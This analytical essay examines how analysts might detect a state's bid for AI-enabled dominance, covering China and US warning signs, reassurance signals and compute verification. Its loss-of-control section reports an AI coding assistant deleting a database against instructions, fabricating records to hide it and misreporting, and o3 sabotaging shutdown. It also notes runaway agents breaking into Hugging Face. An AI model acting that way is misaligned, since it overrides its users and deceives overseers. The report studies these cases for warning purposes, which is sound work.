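The most diagnostic signs tend to be the hardest to see or the last to appear. An actor bidding for dominance has most reason to hide whatever would give it away, and it has reason to delay expensive and provocative steps until its AI has produced something worth the risk. The early, visible signs are weak evidence because companies and ordinary defence ministries produce them all the time. An analyst who waits for a strong sign may get it too late for it to be useful, and so has to assess the weaker ones together.

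### Order and coincidence

Counting the signs would not help much, because the United States would score highly on any list of them, and nearly as highly if nobody in Washington had ever considered a bid for dominance. It already has missile defences, submarine tracking, classified AI work and laboratories with powerful unreleased models.

Before combining signs, the analyst should set aside those that share an innocent cause, such as guards, secrecy and underground building that all follow the bombing of a nearby data centre. A spy scandal, a new president or a large defence budget can also set off many seemingly unrelated programmes at once.

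The remaining signs are more informative if they had no ordinary reason to begin together. Navies, AI companies and foreign ministries work to different timetables. Suppose that in one season a navy ordered a huge fleet of submarine-hunting drones, an AI company withdrew its best model without explanation, and the government ended AI cooperation with its allies. Each would be easy to explain alone, but few things other than a common plan would explain all three. One alternative is a secret warning about a rival, which could prompt all three to launch urgent programmes, so the analyst also needs to ask what the government might recently have learned.

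The same signs can be harder to explain innocently when they appear in a different order. Suppose a rival sabotages one of a country's data centres, and the country then hardens the others, rejects the rival's demand for inspections, withholds its newest model and orders more interceptors. Fear explains the whole sequence. Now suppose nobody has threatened the country, and it starts by withholding the model, although it has reported no danger. It then orders interceptors in numbers it has never needed before, hardens its data centres and refuses inspections. In this case, the country is preparing for a reaction to something its rivals have not yet seen.

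If a country is making a bid for dominance through AI, its large military orders should also follow a jump in what its AI can do, and should be for things that AI has made possible or much cheaper. Golden Dome fits this pattern poorly, because Trump ordered it in January 2025, when AI did very little of the leading laboratories' research. But a government could adapt an old programme to a new purpose, so a sudden expansion or redesign after such a jump would matter more than the original order.

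Hindsight makes almost any series of events look like a plan. Analysts can guard against this by writing down beforehand the order of events they would expect from a bid for dominance and the order they would expect from fear, then comparing both with a chronology of the kind Grabo favoured.

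## What have analysts found when they looked at China and the United States?

In July 2022, Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *China's Advanced AI Research*, probably the fullest public attempt at a warning system for AI. They wanted to find out from public sources who in China was working towards general AI, by which they meant software that can act on its own in unfamiliar situations. They called their pilot a "watchboard".

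China's government announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030 and gain a "first mover advantage". The CSET team thought such an advantage implied an ever-widening lead, because AI might learn to build better versions of itself. But the team also knew that around 1960 many Americans had believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist, and it feared that exaggerated reports about China could likewise start a crash programme and a needless arms race. It set out to prevent false alarms as well as missed warnings, unlike the KGB officers who ran RYAN.

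### How the watchboard worked

The team first built a database of Chinese organisations and scientists from public websites, AGI conference programmes and journal bylines. The database could show who had written papers together. Software then searched the database, a large collection of scientific papers and the news for keywords in English and Chinese, and alerted an analyst to any matches. The team expected to use 100 to 200 keywords.

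The keywords were based on two lists of indicators, 31 for general activities and 20 for types of research. The team noted that weapons of mass destruction already had indicators, but general AI had no ready-made set because experts did not agree on the goal and there were no precedents. The team therefore developed its own from the literature on AGI and its risks.

Most of the 31 general entries are signs of progress that any country with a healthy AI industry would produce, such as better algorithms, faster chips, larger budgets, new buildings and seminars on AGI. Perhaps six could be evidence of purpose: "black" (secret) programmes, the disappearance of researchers or lines of research, expressions of intent, statements about an "AI arms race", work at universities with close military ties, and talk of a "singleton". The list also includes concentrations of computing power, but these are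 evidence only of capability unless the analyst knows what the computers are for.

"Singleton" is Bostrom's word for a world order in which a single body makes the most important decisions and nobody can challenge it. It is the only entry that comes close to describing a bid for dominance, but philosophers are much more likely to publish articles about singletons than a government trying to become one would be.

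Keyword alerts are also badly suited to the other signs of purpose. A secret programme publishes little that would trigger them, and they cannot detect when a scientist publishes less than usual. The database is more promising for that, because an analyst could use it to compare each scientist's output from year to year, as Flerov did with fission papers in the library at Voronezh.

### Xiamen and Wuhan

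The CSET team reported one success, at Xiamen University. A 2017 survey of AGI projects had dropped the university, where computer scientist Hugo de Garis once ran a project to build an artificial brain. In 2021 the team searched again and found a new AI institute there with an unusually large number of tenured and tenure-track staff. Xiamen researchers had also written papers with four of China's largest technology companies, including 93 with Tencent.

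The team admitted it had not found a "hot" AGI programme, but thought this probably made no difference because the university was clearly moving back towards the subject. That conclusion seems generous, since the team looked at Xiamen because of de Garis's old project and found what it half expected to find, a habit Heuer warned about. A large university with no plans for AGI might also write papers with Tencent. The search found work that a survey had missed, but none of it showed what the Chinese state might want AGI for.

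Meanwhile the team overlooked signs of Wuhan's importance in AI. In 2020 it had compiled a list of Chinese state grants for research on AI and the brain, which averaged about $115,000. It left two grants to professors in Wuhan, worth $10.2 million and $2.8 million, out of its totals as outliers. In May 2021 it did not notice that a large AI computing centre had opened in the city, or that a state institute and the technology company Huawei had announced a platform for general AI there. When it ranked Chinese institutions by number of AI papers that year, it was surprised to find three from Wuhan in the top 20, one of which had topped the same ranking in 2015.

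All these signs were public. The team excluded the larger grant because it was nearly 90 times the average. Statisticians drop outliers to avoid distorting an average, but doing so also removes the unusual figures that a warning analyst is looking for.

It is less clear that an earlier alert would have been a warning of anything. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that researchers in Wuhan are putting AI into factories and public services. They have also built a "social simulator", which models how people in a city behave so that officials can test policies and spot trouble early. This may well be bad for people in Wuhan, but its main purpose seems to be economic growth and control at home. The Chinese models that attracted most attention abroad came from DeepSeek and other developers outside Wuhan. The 2022 list of institutions could not have included DeepSeek,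 which was founded in 2023.

The CSET team had asked for a permanent staff of about 11 people, six of them Chinese linguists, and offered to give its methods to any non-commercial American or allied organisation that would use them. The team noted that China had monitored foreign science since 1958 and had about 100,000 people doing so. The pilot apparently never became the service the team wanted. In 2025 three of the watchboard's four authors wrote that the United States and its allies still lacked a reliable way to track Chinese AI, and repeated their "standing plea" for one.

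### Indicators for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has since applied warning methods to the behaviour of AI systems themselves. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define loss of control as a state in which an AI system has gone so far beyond its limits that its operators can no longer prevent or reverse the results. They propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, taking resources without permission, pursuing a goal that only resembles the intended one, and gradual drift from safe behaviour.

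Some analysts keep the old distinction between indicators and indications, and collect examples of indications. In 2025, for instance, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then generated more than 4,000 fake user records, which hid the damage, and falsely told its user that the data was unrecoverable.

Analysts can place such evidence on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers behaviour that appears only in research, level 2 covers isolated incidents in ordinary use, and level 3 covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm, and level 5 covers a breakdown of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and their definitions would make it hard to determine. For example, the deleted database was an isolated incident,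 which suggests level 2, but it involved concealment and measurable harm, which suggest level 4.

Researchers can test these indicators in repeated trials, a great advantage over CSET's, since they can't run such trials on the Chinese government. When Palisade Research, a safety organisation, tried to shut down OpenAI's o3 model in the middle of a task, the model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. When the researchers gave clearer instructions, some models did it less often. Researchers can use such trials to measure how often a behaviour appears under different conditions, which they need to know to calculate a likelihood ratio.

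Each kind of warning can help analysts interpret the other. If a laboratory withholds a model after recording several incidents of scheming, concern about safety is a more plausible explanation than if it had recorded none. But the same event may appear on both lists of warning signs. An AI system improving itself is a sign of lost control if nobody authorised the improvement, and may be part of a bid for dominance if a government did.

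### Is China racing to AGI?

Most public debate about China's intentions has been about whether it is racing to AGI. Racing to AGI differs from bidding for dominance, but the debate is a good exercise in weighing competing hypotheses because the two sides mostly agree on the facts.

In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published a dialogue between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to build AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer says that the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, stressed developing AGI in the spring of 2023. The Skeptic replies that the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, soon explained it as AI that can do many tasks. When the industry ministry offered money for AGI, it wanted data centres with just 1,024 chips and put AGI in the same funding round as the metaverse.

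They also disagree about money. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised AI companies 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over five years. The Believer sees this as obvious commitment. The Skeptic points out that it comes to $28 billion a year, while planned spending on Stargate, the American data-centre project led by OpenAI, was $100 billion a year. The Chinese money also has to cover robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials, and it comes from state banks that are reluctant to fund risky research.

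Chips are the Skeptic's best evidence. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000 chips each, the size American companies were building. But the chips were scattered among smaller clusters, and many were underused. The Believer blames American export controls for the lack of big clusters. The Skeptic answers that China has enough chips, but no investor believes in AGI strongly enough to bring them together.

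The table follows Heuer's method, listing the main items of evidence with a rough judgement of how likely each would be under three explanations. It leaves out two other explanations, protection against theft and safety caution, because this evidence has little bearing on them.

| Evidence in the dialogue | Ordinary progress | Crash programme | Dominance bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Politburo stresses AGI, or general-purpose AI | Likely | Likely | Likely |
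| The Bank of China spreads 1 trillion yuan over many industries | Likely | Possible | Possible |
| Chips lie scattered among small clusters | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Companies wait months for permission to release chatbots | Likely | Possible | Possible |
| Founders such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng say AGI is their goal | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| A vice-premier says China will not compete without restraint | Likely | Possible | Possible |

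The scattered chips are the Skeptic's main evidence, and they count only if China could have gathered them and chose not to. Some of the Skeptic's other points are weaker than they look. Baidu's months-long wait for a licence to offer its chatbot to the public delayed the release, not the research, so it does little to show that China is in no hurry. A state racing in secret might even be content to keep its models off the market. The vice-premier's promise of restraint has the same weakness as Saddam Hussein's promise not to retaliate.

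Hardly anything in the table distinguishes a crash programme from a bid, so even strong evidence of a race would be limited evidence of a bid. Suppose that one race in ten would be a bid and that every bid would involve a race. If new evidence raised the probability of a race from 20 to 40 per cent, the probability of a bid would rise from 2 to 4 per cent. The founders' openness counts slightly against a bid, since a government with something to hide might have told them to keep quiet.

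ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. It also thought China was less united than the question implied, since some founders dream of AGI while officials want practical results. ChinaTalk said it might change its mind if the government or major investors began radically centralising resources while changing their public tone. Heuer recommended naming such signs in advance, which few people who argue about China do.

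Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reached a similar conclusion later that year in The Wire China. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that the real race was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

### The Jamestown Foundation's opposite reading

The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published the most direct challenge to this view in 2025. In it, Johnson draws on many of the same kinds of documents and concludes that AGI has been a Chinese state goal for years. The 2017 plan mentions theory for general AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute devoted to general AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI and win the advantage, and that August the government set targets for spreading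 AI through the economy by 2027, 2030 and 2035.

The sceptics take that last document as evidence that China cares about applications. Johnson argues that applications and frontier research support each other, because useful products bring the Party legitimacy and money while it pursues AGI. This is a fair objection to the view that a country must choose between the two, since American companies sell chatbots while pursuing AGI.

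But the argument makes the hypothesis harder to test. If spending on hospitals and factories is as consistent with a race to AGI as with a lack of interest in it, the spending is no longer evidence for either. Johnson also argues that Xi's 2018 speech on AI presupposed an ambition to build AGI without using the term, and that the 2025 targets "effectively" made applied AGI a national benchmark, though the passages Johnson quotes are about AI agents and smart devices.

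Johnson expects success to close the gap with American firms, tie AI models to the Party's rule and give China more influence abroad. Even if Johnson is right, this would not be a bid for dominance. A country trying to catch up may later try to get permanently ahead, but Johnson presents no evidence that China's leaders have decided to do so.

### What changed in 2026

The Skeptic's point about translation has become weaker. China's five-year plan of March 2026 proposes exploring paths to AGI and, separately, developing general-purpose large models. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the term for AGI can therefore no longer be dismissed as another name for general-purpose AI. However, the plan's summary does not mention AGI, and the government's AI agenda for the year still put concrete deployment first. Qian considers Beijing curious about AGI but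 not yet convinced of it.

Many of the Chinese scientists Qian quotes expect AI to reach human-level intelligence by acting in the physical world through robots, not just by writing better code. This would be slow, but it would suit a country with many factories and too few advanced chips. It would also make warning harder. Local governments already pay for centres where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, and an analyst looking for giant data centres could easily classify these as industrial policy, which they probably are.

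Chinese laboratories have also been automating their research without using American terms for it. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute published research on a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that by November Chinese laboratory leaders were discussing it openly, and the developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". A watchboard that counted uses of the phrase would have shown a surge more than a year after some of the work began.

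The tone has changed, which was half of ChinaTalk's test, but there is much less sign of the other half, a radical centralisation of resources. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes companies competing to make AI cheaper, spread it more widely and put it into cars, phones and robots. It also reports that when the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to help its own chipmakers. A government that thought the next year or two would settle the balance of power would probably have imported every chip it could, unless it distrusted the chips or expected Washington to cut off the supply again.

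China's best-known developers also continue to give their models away, which a country bidding for dominance would probably have stopped. *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, a Chinese commentary (Zhou Li, 2026), reports that in July and August 2026 Moonshot and DeepSeek released new models that anyone can download.

### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a surprising essay, *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*. In it, Qing Yuan (2026) warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing also writes that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage on 27 November.

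According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy. Translation is again a problem, because some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of progress.

*Qiushi*'s phrase also differs from the keyword for "intelligence explosion" on CSET's watchboard, a Chinese term that literally means "knowledge explosion". An alert on that keyword would have missed the most important sentence in the essay. The essay would still have matched another keyword, "autonomous learning", which appears in its first line, but that term is common in Chinese writing about AI.

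The essay's implications for a bid are less clear than its language suggests. ChinaTalk's Believer had argued that nobody worries about AGI destroying humanity without believing that AGI is possible. If so, the essay is evidence that some people close to China's leaders now take very powerful AI seriously. A government needs that belief to make a bid, but also to start a crash programme or to become cautious. The essay therefore makes it less likely that ordinary commerce fully explains Chinese thinking, but it doesn't show whether a bid, a crash programme or caution is the better explanation.

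Its proposals are cautious but not drastic. A companion article on *Qiushi*'s website says AI should remain under human control at all times and suggests that countries build trust by cooperating first on subjects such as weather warnings and public health, but it does not call for a slowdown. In July, Xi had similarly compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to the state news agency Xinhua. Such statements are easy to make, but a government that was secretly relying on an intelligence explosion would have had little to gain by telling its rivals that it took the idea seriously.

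Three days after the essay appeared, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short published account adds little detail.

### How the United States looks from Beijing

A Chinese analyst could apply CSET's list to the United States, which by a rough count meets more than 20 of the 31 general entries. These include faster chips, larger budgets, new buildings, foreign specialists and AGI seminars. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, has talked of an "AI arms race", and the Harris brothers' plan for a possibly permanent advantage could be read as talk of a singleton. On a very literal reading, the entry for hacking technology companies could also apply, because OpenAI's runaway agents broke into Hugging Face.

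Most of those signs show only that the United States has a large AI industry. The country also shows every sign on a shorter list that points more directly to a bid for dominance, and these are harder to dismiss.

| Sign | What Beijing can see | What a defender would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Declared aim of dominance | A presidential order of January 2025 makes "global AI dominance" American policy | The order also speaks of prosperity and security, and politicians boast |
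| Concentrated computing power | Four companies announced AI spending of $650 billion for 2026 | They are competing with one another for customers |
| Withheld models | Laboratories have much stronger models than they sell | Testing takes time, and some models may be unsafe |
| Chip controls | Washington limits China's access to the best chips | It wants to keep them from China's armed forces |
| State control of laboratories | Officials have discussed taking shares and have cut off foreign users | The cut-off lasted weeks, and shares bring in money |
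| Military use | American forces reportedly used AI to choose targets in Iran | Armies use new technology in ordinary wars |

The defender has a reasonable answer in every row, but six separate explanations are less convincing than one. A suspicious analyst might say that a single plan explains all six rows. The defender could reply that rivalry with China also explains them, since a country that feared China, and whose companies were competing for an enormous market, would do the same things. Either explanation gives the rows a common cause, so they are far from independent.

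The declared aim of "dominance" deserves less weight than the word suggests, because it can mean selling more than anyone else, and the Trump administration also uses it about energy. The Wire China also found the administration more sceptical of AGI than its predecessor and more interested in having the world use American technology. A country seeking power over everyone might sell its technology widely to make others dependent on it, but it would be unlikely to sell them the means to catch up.

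Chip controls are better evidence because they cost American chipmakers sales, so commercial motives don't explain them. According to The Wire China, the Biden administration reportedly adopted them partly to secure a lead over China in AGI, and it added a rule limiting other countries' access to American technology. The debate about China mostly lacks this kind of evidence of purpose. But a government might want a lead because it fears being behind, and a lead is far short of a position that nobody can ever challenge. The Trump administration dropped the wider rule in 2025. It also relaxed the controls on the H200, which let China buy chips that a government bidding for dominance would surely have withheld.

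Not all Chinese writers see a master plan behind American AI policy. Zhou describes a government that is tightening its grip on AI, pressing companies to hand over about 5 per cent of their shares and backing Stargate to consolidate its advantage. But Zhou notes that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk although American forces had reportedly been using AI against Iran. Zhou concludes that Washington is deeply divided over who should control the technology. Heuer warned that people tend to see a rival's actions as more centrally directed than they are, a mistake Zhou avoids at least as well as the Americans who describe all of Chinese AI as one project.

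Official Chinese complaints are more about exclusion than conquest. An article on *Qiushi*'s website accuses "certain countries" of treating AI as a security matter, repeatedly imposing export controls and forming small clubs outside the United Nations. It says this has damaged trust between the major powers and held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The United States is plainly the main target, though the article does not name it. Officials who believed that Washington was close to unchallengeable power might sound more alarmed, at least in private, where outsiders cannot hear them.

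By ChinaTalk's test, the United States is already racing, and its companies would probably agree. American investors have concentrated enormous resources in a few companies, and American leaders talk about winning. Before suspecting a bid for dominance, an analyst in Beijing would also want to see the government take over those resources for a purpose that customers do not pay for.

The chip trade may be a better indicator than speeches. When Washington let Nvidia sell the H200 to China and Beijing limited how many its companies could buy, neither government acted as though the next few years would decide which country dominated the world. The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres is evidence to the contrary, and Congress is considering stricter controls. If Washington stopped selling China advanced chips while Beijing dropped its limits and bought whatever it could find,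 both would look more like countries in a crash programme, and each would have new evidence for suspecting the other of something worse.

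## Can a state hide a bid, or show that it is not making one?

In December 1995 American analysts saw vehicles and equipment moving at Pokhran, India's nuclear test site, and concluded that India was preparing a test. The American ambassador told India to stop and showed Indian officials the satellite pictures. India suspended its preparations, but it had learned what the analysts were looking for, as Clark (2021) recounts in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*.

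When India prepared again in 1998, its crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking places by dawn. They hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and plants. Scientists travelled under false names and wore army fatigues at the site. More than a thousand miles away, India made a routine test of an anti-aircraft missile look like preparations for a ballistic missile launch, and American satellites reportedly watched that instead. Indian diplomats promised there would be no surprise tests. The explosions on 11 May took Washington by surprise.

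Deception was only one reason. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, notes that satellite pictures could have given early warning but that nobody analysed them in time. When a government gives assurances, Clark advises analysts to look for evidence of the opposite. It makes sense to look, but the assurance isn't evidence of guilt, because an innocent government would give it too.

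Showing India the ambassador's pictures delayed its test by more than two years but made the next attempt harder to detect. A government that confronts a rival with evidence of a bid for AI dominance would face the same trade-off.

### What is a known sign still worth?

The rare sign in the earlier calculations appears in 30 per cent of bids and 1 per cent of innocent cases, so seeing it raises the probability of a bid from 2 to 38 per cent. If bidders learn that analysts are looking for it, and nine in ten of those who would have shown it avoid it, it appears in only 3 per cent of bids. Seeing it then raises the probability to just under 6 per cent. Its absence used to lower the estimate to 1.4 per cent, but now leaves it at almost 2 per cent.

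A bidder could easily avoid many of the signs at AI laboratories. It could keep selling last year's model, send researchers to conferences, put a civilian in charge and never use the word "dominance". But it would still need chips and some way of finding its rival's submarines. Analysts can therefore publish a list of the steps that a bid requires without helping a bidder much, although the bidder may still disguise those steps.

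Innocent states can also make a sign less useful by showing it on purpose. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet long-range missiles when the country had only a handful, which encouraged Americans to believe in the missile gap. A government that is behind in AI might similarly hint at a secret breakthrough to deter an attack or attract investors. If such boasting made the rare sign appear in 3 per cent of innocent cases instead of 1 per cent, and bidders kept avoiding it, the sign would no longer help analysts tell bidders from innocent states.

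### Acts that a bidder would not copy

An innocent state has trouble reassuring its rivals, because a bidder can copy most of what it does. Game theorists call the result "pooling" when both types of state send the same signal, and "separating" when only one type sends it. A reassuring act can separate them only if a state planning a bid would lose more from it than the bid is worth to that state, while an innocent state would lose little enough to go through with it.

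*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. In the paper's model, a rival decides whether to attack before the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage. The rival does not know whether American leaders are restrained or ambitious.

To illustrate the model, suppose an attack would do 40 units of harm to the United States, and exploiting the advantage would be worth 100 to ambitious leaders and nothing to restrained ones. Restrained leaders would pay up to 40 for a gesture that reassured the rival and prevented the attack, such as a huge gift of foreign aid. Ambitious leaders would pay up to 140, because they would also gain the 100. Any gift too expensive for ambitious leaders is therefore too expensive for restrained ones as well.

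A conditional penalty works better. Suppose the United States instead deposits something worth 120 with a third party, which will return it unless the United States exploits its advantage. Restrained leaders would lose nothing, and ambitious leaders would leave the advantage unused because exploiting it would gain them 100 but lose them 120.

The rival still cannot tell from this deposit which kind of leaders the United States has, because both kinds would make it to avoid the attack, but the rival no longer needs to know. It could tell them apart only if the deposit exceeded 140 and ambitious leaders preferred being attacked now to holding an advantage they could not use. Ambitious leaders might prefer the attack if they were sure that the rival would otherwise overtake them.

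### Five ways to reassure a rival

Patell and Guest take four kinds of costly signal from the political scientist Kai Quek and add a fifth method, which removes the option of aggression.

| Method | When the state pays | Example | Would it restrain an ambitious state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | Only if breaking the promise costs more than the bid is worth |
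| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops in a crisis | No |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a nuclear base abroad | No |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party | Only if the deposit is large enough |
| Foreclosure guarantee | It gives up the option | Weapons that cannot strike first | Yes, if rivals can verify it |

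The examples of the troops and the base come from older research on threats, in which a state can show that it is willing to fight by making a sacrifice. They work badly as reassurance for the same reason that the gift of foreign aid does.

Tying hands is the most familiar method, but a state that dominated the world would have little to fear from other governments' disapproval, and its own voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to an enemy. Patell and Guest suggest strengthening such promises by giving Congress more control over the use of force. The wording would matter, because one earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An AI-run first strike might not meet that definition, since it could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

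If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, an ambitious state can wait until then to make its bid. Patell and Guest propose keeping American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control, while Americans use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival.

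Foreclosure guarantees would be the most reassuring, but they are the furthest from existing technology. A weapon that could fire only after an enemy attack would have to detect an attack reliably, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. A missile that switched itself off over the rival's territory would be simpler, since it would only need to track its own location. An AI system that refused to help with conquest would have to build the same refusal into every system it helped to create. Rivals would also need to know that there was no other system without the restriction.

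### Why AI makes reassurance harder

The prize may be larger than any loss a state could accept in advance. If AI made a country ten times richer, a deposit that looked enormous when the country made it would look small by the time the country could break its promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

They also describe a type shift problem, in which a state's intentions may change once it gains power. Restrained leaders may lose an election, or may come to enjoy having no rivals. If a war would do the rival 40 units of harm and subjugation would do it 500, the rival in the model attacks when it thinks the chance of subjugation is above 40/500, or 8 per cent. It could be certain that today's American leaders are sincere and still attack because it sees a 10 per cent chance that they will change or that ambitious ones will replace them.

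Reassurance is easier if the rival is also unsure whether AI could bring dominance at all. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to subjugate the rival. The overall chance of subjugation is 10 per cent. Suppose also that this is just enough to make the rival attack. A modest measure that halved the chance of the United States using its advantage would lower the overall chance to 5 per cent and prevent the war. If the rival were certain that the United States was about to gain such an advantage, the same measure would only lower the chance of subjugation from 50 to 25 per cent, and the rival would still attack.

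This is a good argument for measures that are easy to take, but they matter only when the rival is fairly close to attacking, since a very doubtful rival would not have attacked anyway. The measures can also alarm the people they are meant to reassure. For example, Patell and Guest propose tighter oversight of the Pentagon's most secret programmes, but acknowledge that a new rule for AI-designed weapons might lead others to think such weapons were coming.

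Washington and Beijing have so far offered each other mostly words. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how their November promise to keep people involved in military decisions would work. A state planning a bid could have made the same promise without giving anything up. Patell and Guest still see some value in regular talks, because governments can use them to renew their assurances as leaders change and to negotiate commitments that require them to give up more.

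### What could an agreement verify?

A state bidding for dominance would have more to lose by promising to limit AI if its rivals could catch it cheating. Governments have long argued about how much inspection this takes. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in the number of inspections. Washington wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow would accept no more than three. That summer they instead banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and still allowed underground tests.

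An AI agreement could start with inspectors visiting declared data centres and counting the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such visits as feasible now, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also lists tamper-proof cameras, inspections at short notice and audits of declared training runs.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, without learning the owner's secrets. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes attaching recording devices to the network cables. For each piece of data passing through, the devices would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the data. The inspectors would keep the hashes and the owner would keep the data. Later the inspectors would choose some hashes at random, and the owner would have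 to put the matching data into a sealed computing facility. The facility would rerun the work and report only what both sides had agreed to disclose.

Sampling is good at catching large-scale cheating. If 1 per cent of the records came from forbidden work, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one record in a million did, the same checks would almost certainly miss it. Cankaya takes a rule from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell that inspection deters cheating if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a bid were worth 100 and the loss from being caught were 120, inspectors would need a more than 83 per cent chance of catching the bid to deter it.

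The equipment need not be very expensive. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Such a device would monitor the data entering and leaving a declared data centre, but would not help inspectors find chips hidden elsewhere.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the fullest assessment of what states can verify. In it, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about the computing done in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. States would have to install special equipment in the data centres and build a facility, trusted by both sides, to check the results confidentially. Rules on AI-enabled weapons are harder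 to verify. States can do so only to a very limited extent now, and could do so to a limited extent after the same five years.

Verification would work best at data centres, but signs from data centres are generally less useful than signs from weapons for telling a bid for dominance from ordinary progress.

American and Chinese researchers contributed to *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which explores how the two governments could check shared safety commitments. Neither government has agreed to such checks.

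### The newest tests

Researchers have begun testing parts of such a system on small numbers of chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between two servers, each with two AI chips. Training a model sent about 1 gigabyte a second between them, around 100,000 times as much as answering text queries. They suggest limiting the connection to 1 megabyte a second, which would make large training runs impractical but still let a company serve its customers. The limit still worked when they tried a training method that sends about a hundredth as much data. However, an innocent company would exceed the limit whenever it loaded a model onto the chips.

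Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and trained a detector to recognise declared work, such as answering queries, from the current the chip drew. The detector flagged anything else as suspicious. Kimpson then hid 188 episodes of training, some only five seconds long, among the queries. The detector caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

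The test also showed how an operator could cheat. Kimpson set the alarm's sensitivity using recordings of about 28 minutes of declared work. When he added 90 seconds of training to those recordings, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training, and no alarm revealed the fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the original recordings. They would also have to monitor far more than the one chip used in the test, which ran a model about 4,000 times smaller than DeepSeek's R1.

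No test has yet shown that such a system would work against a determined government. But it would not have to be perfect, because a bid would probably need a lot of hidden computing over many months. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws a similar lesson from nuclear verification and advises against planning for the worst case.

### Activity and purpose

Verification can more easily show what activity took place than what it was for. An alarm from Kimpson's detector means only that the chip did something its owner had not declared. The chip might have been training a secret model or running an ordinary scientific program. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation. Cankaya adds that a mismatch may come from a software error or a cosmic ray, and that governments would need an agreed procedure for finding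 the cause.

Rerunning a job could reveal more, since the inspectors' facility could check what somebody had asked the model to do. But a government might ask it to design a cheaper interceptor either for ordinary defence or for a bid. Governments would also try hardest to exempt military work from inspection.

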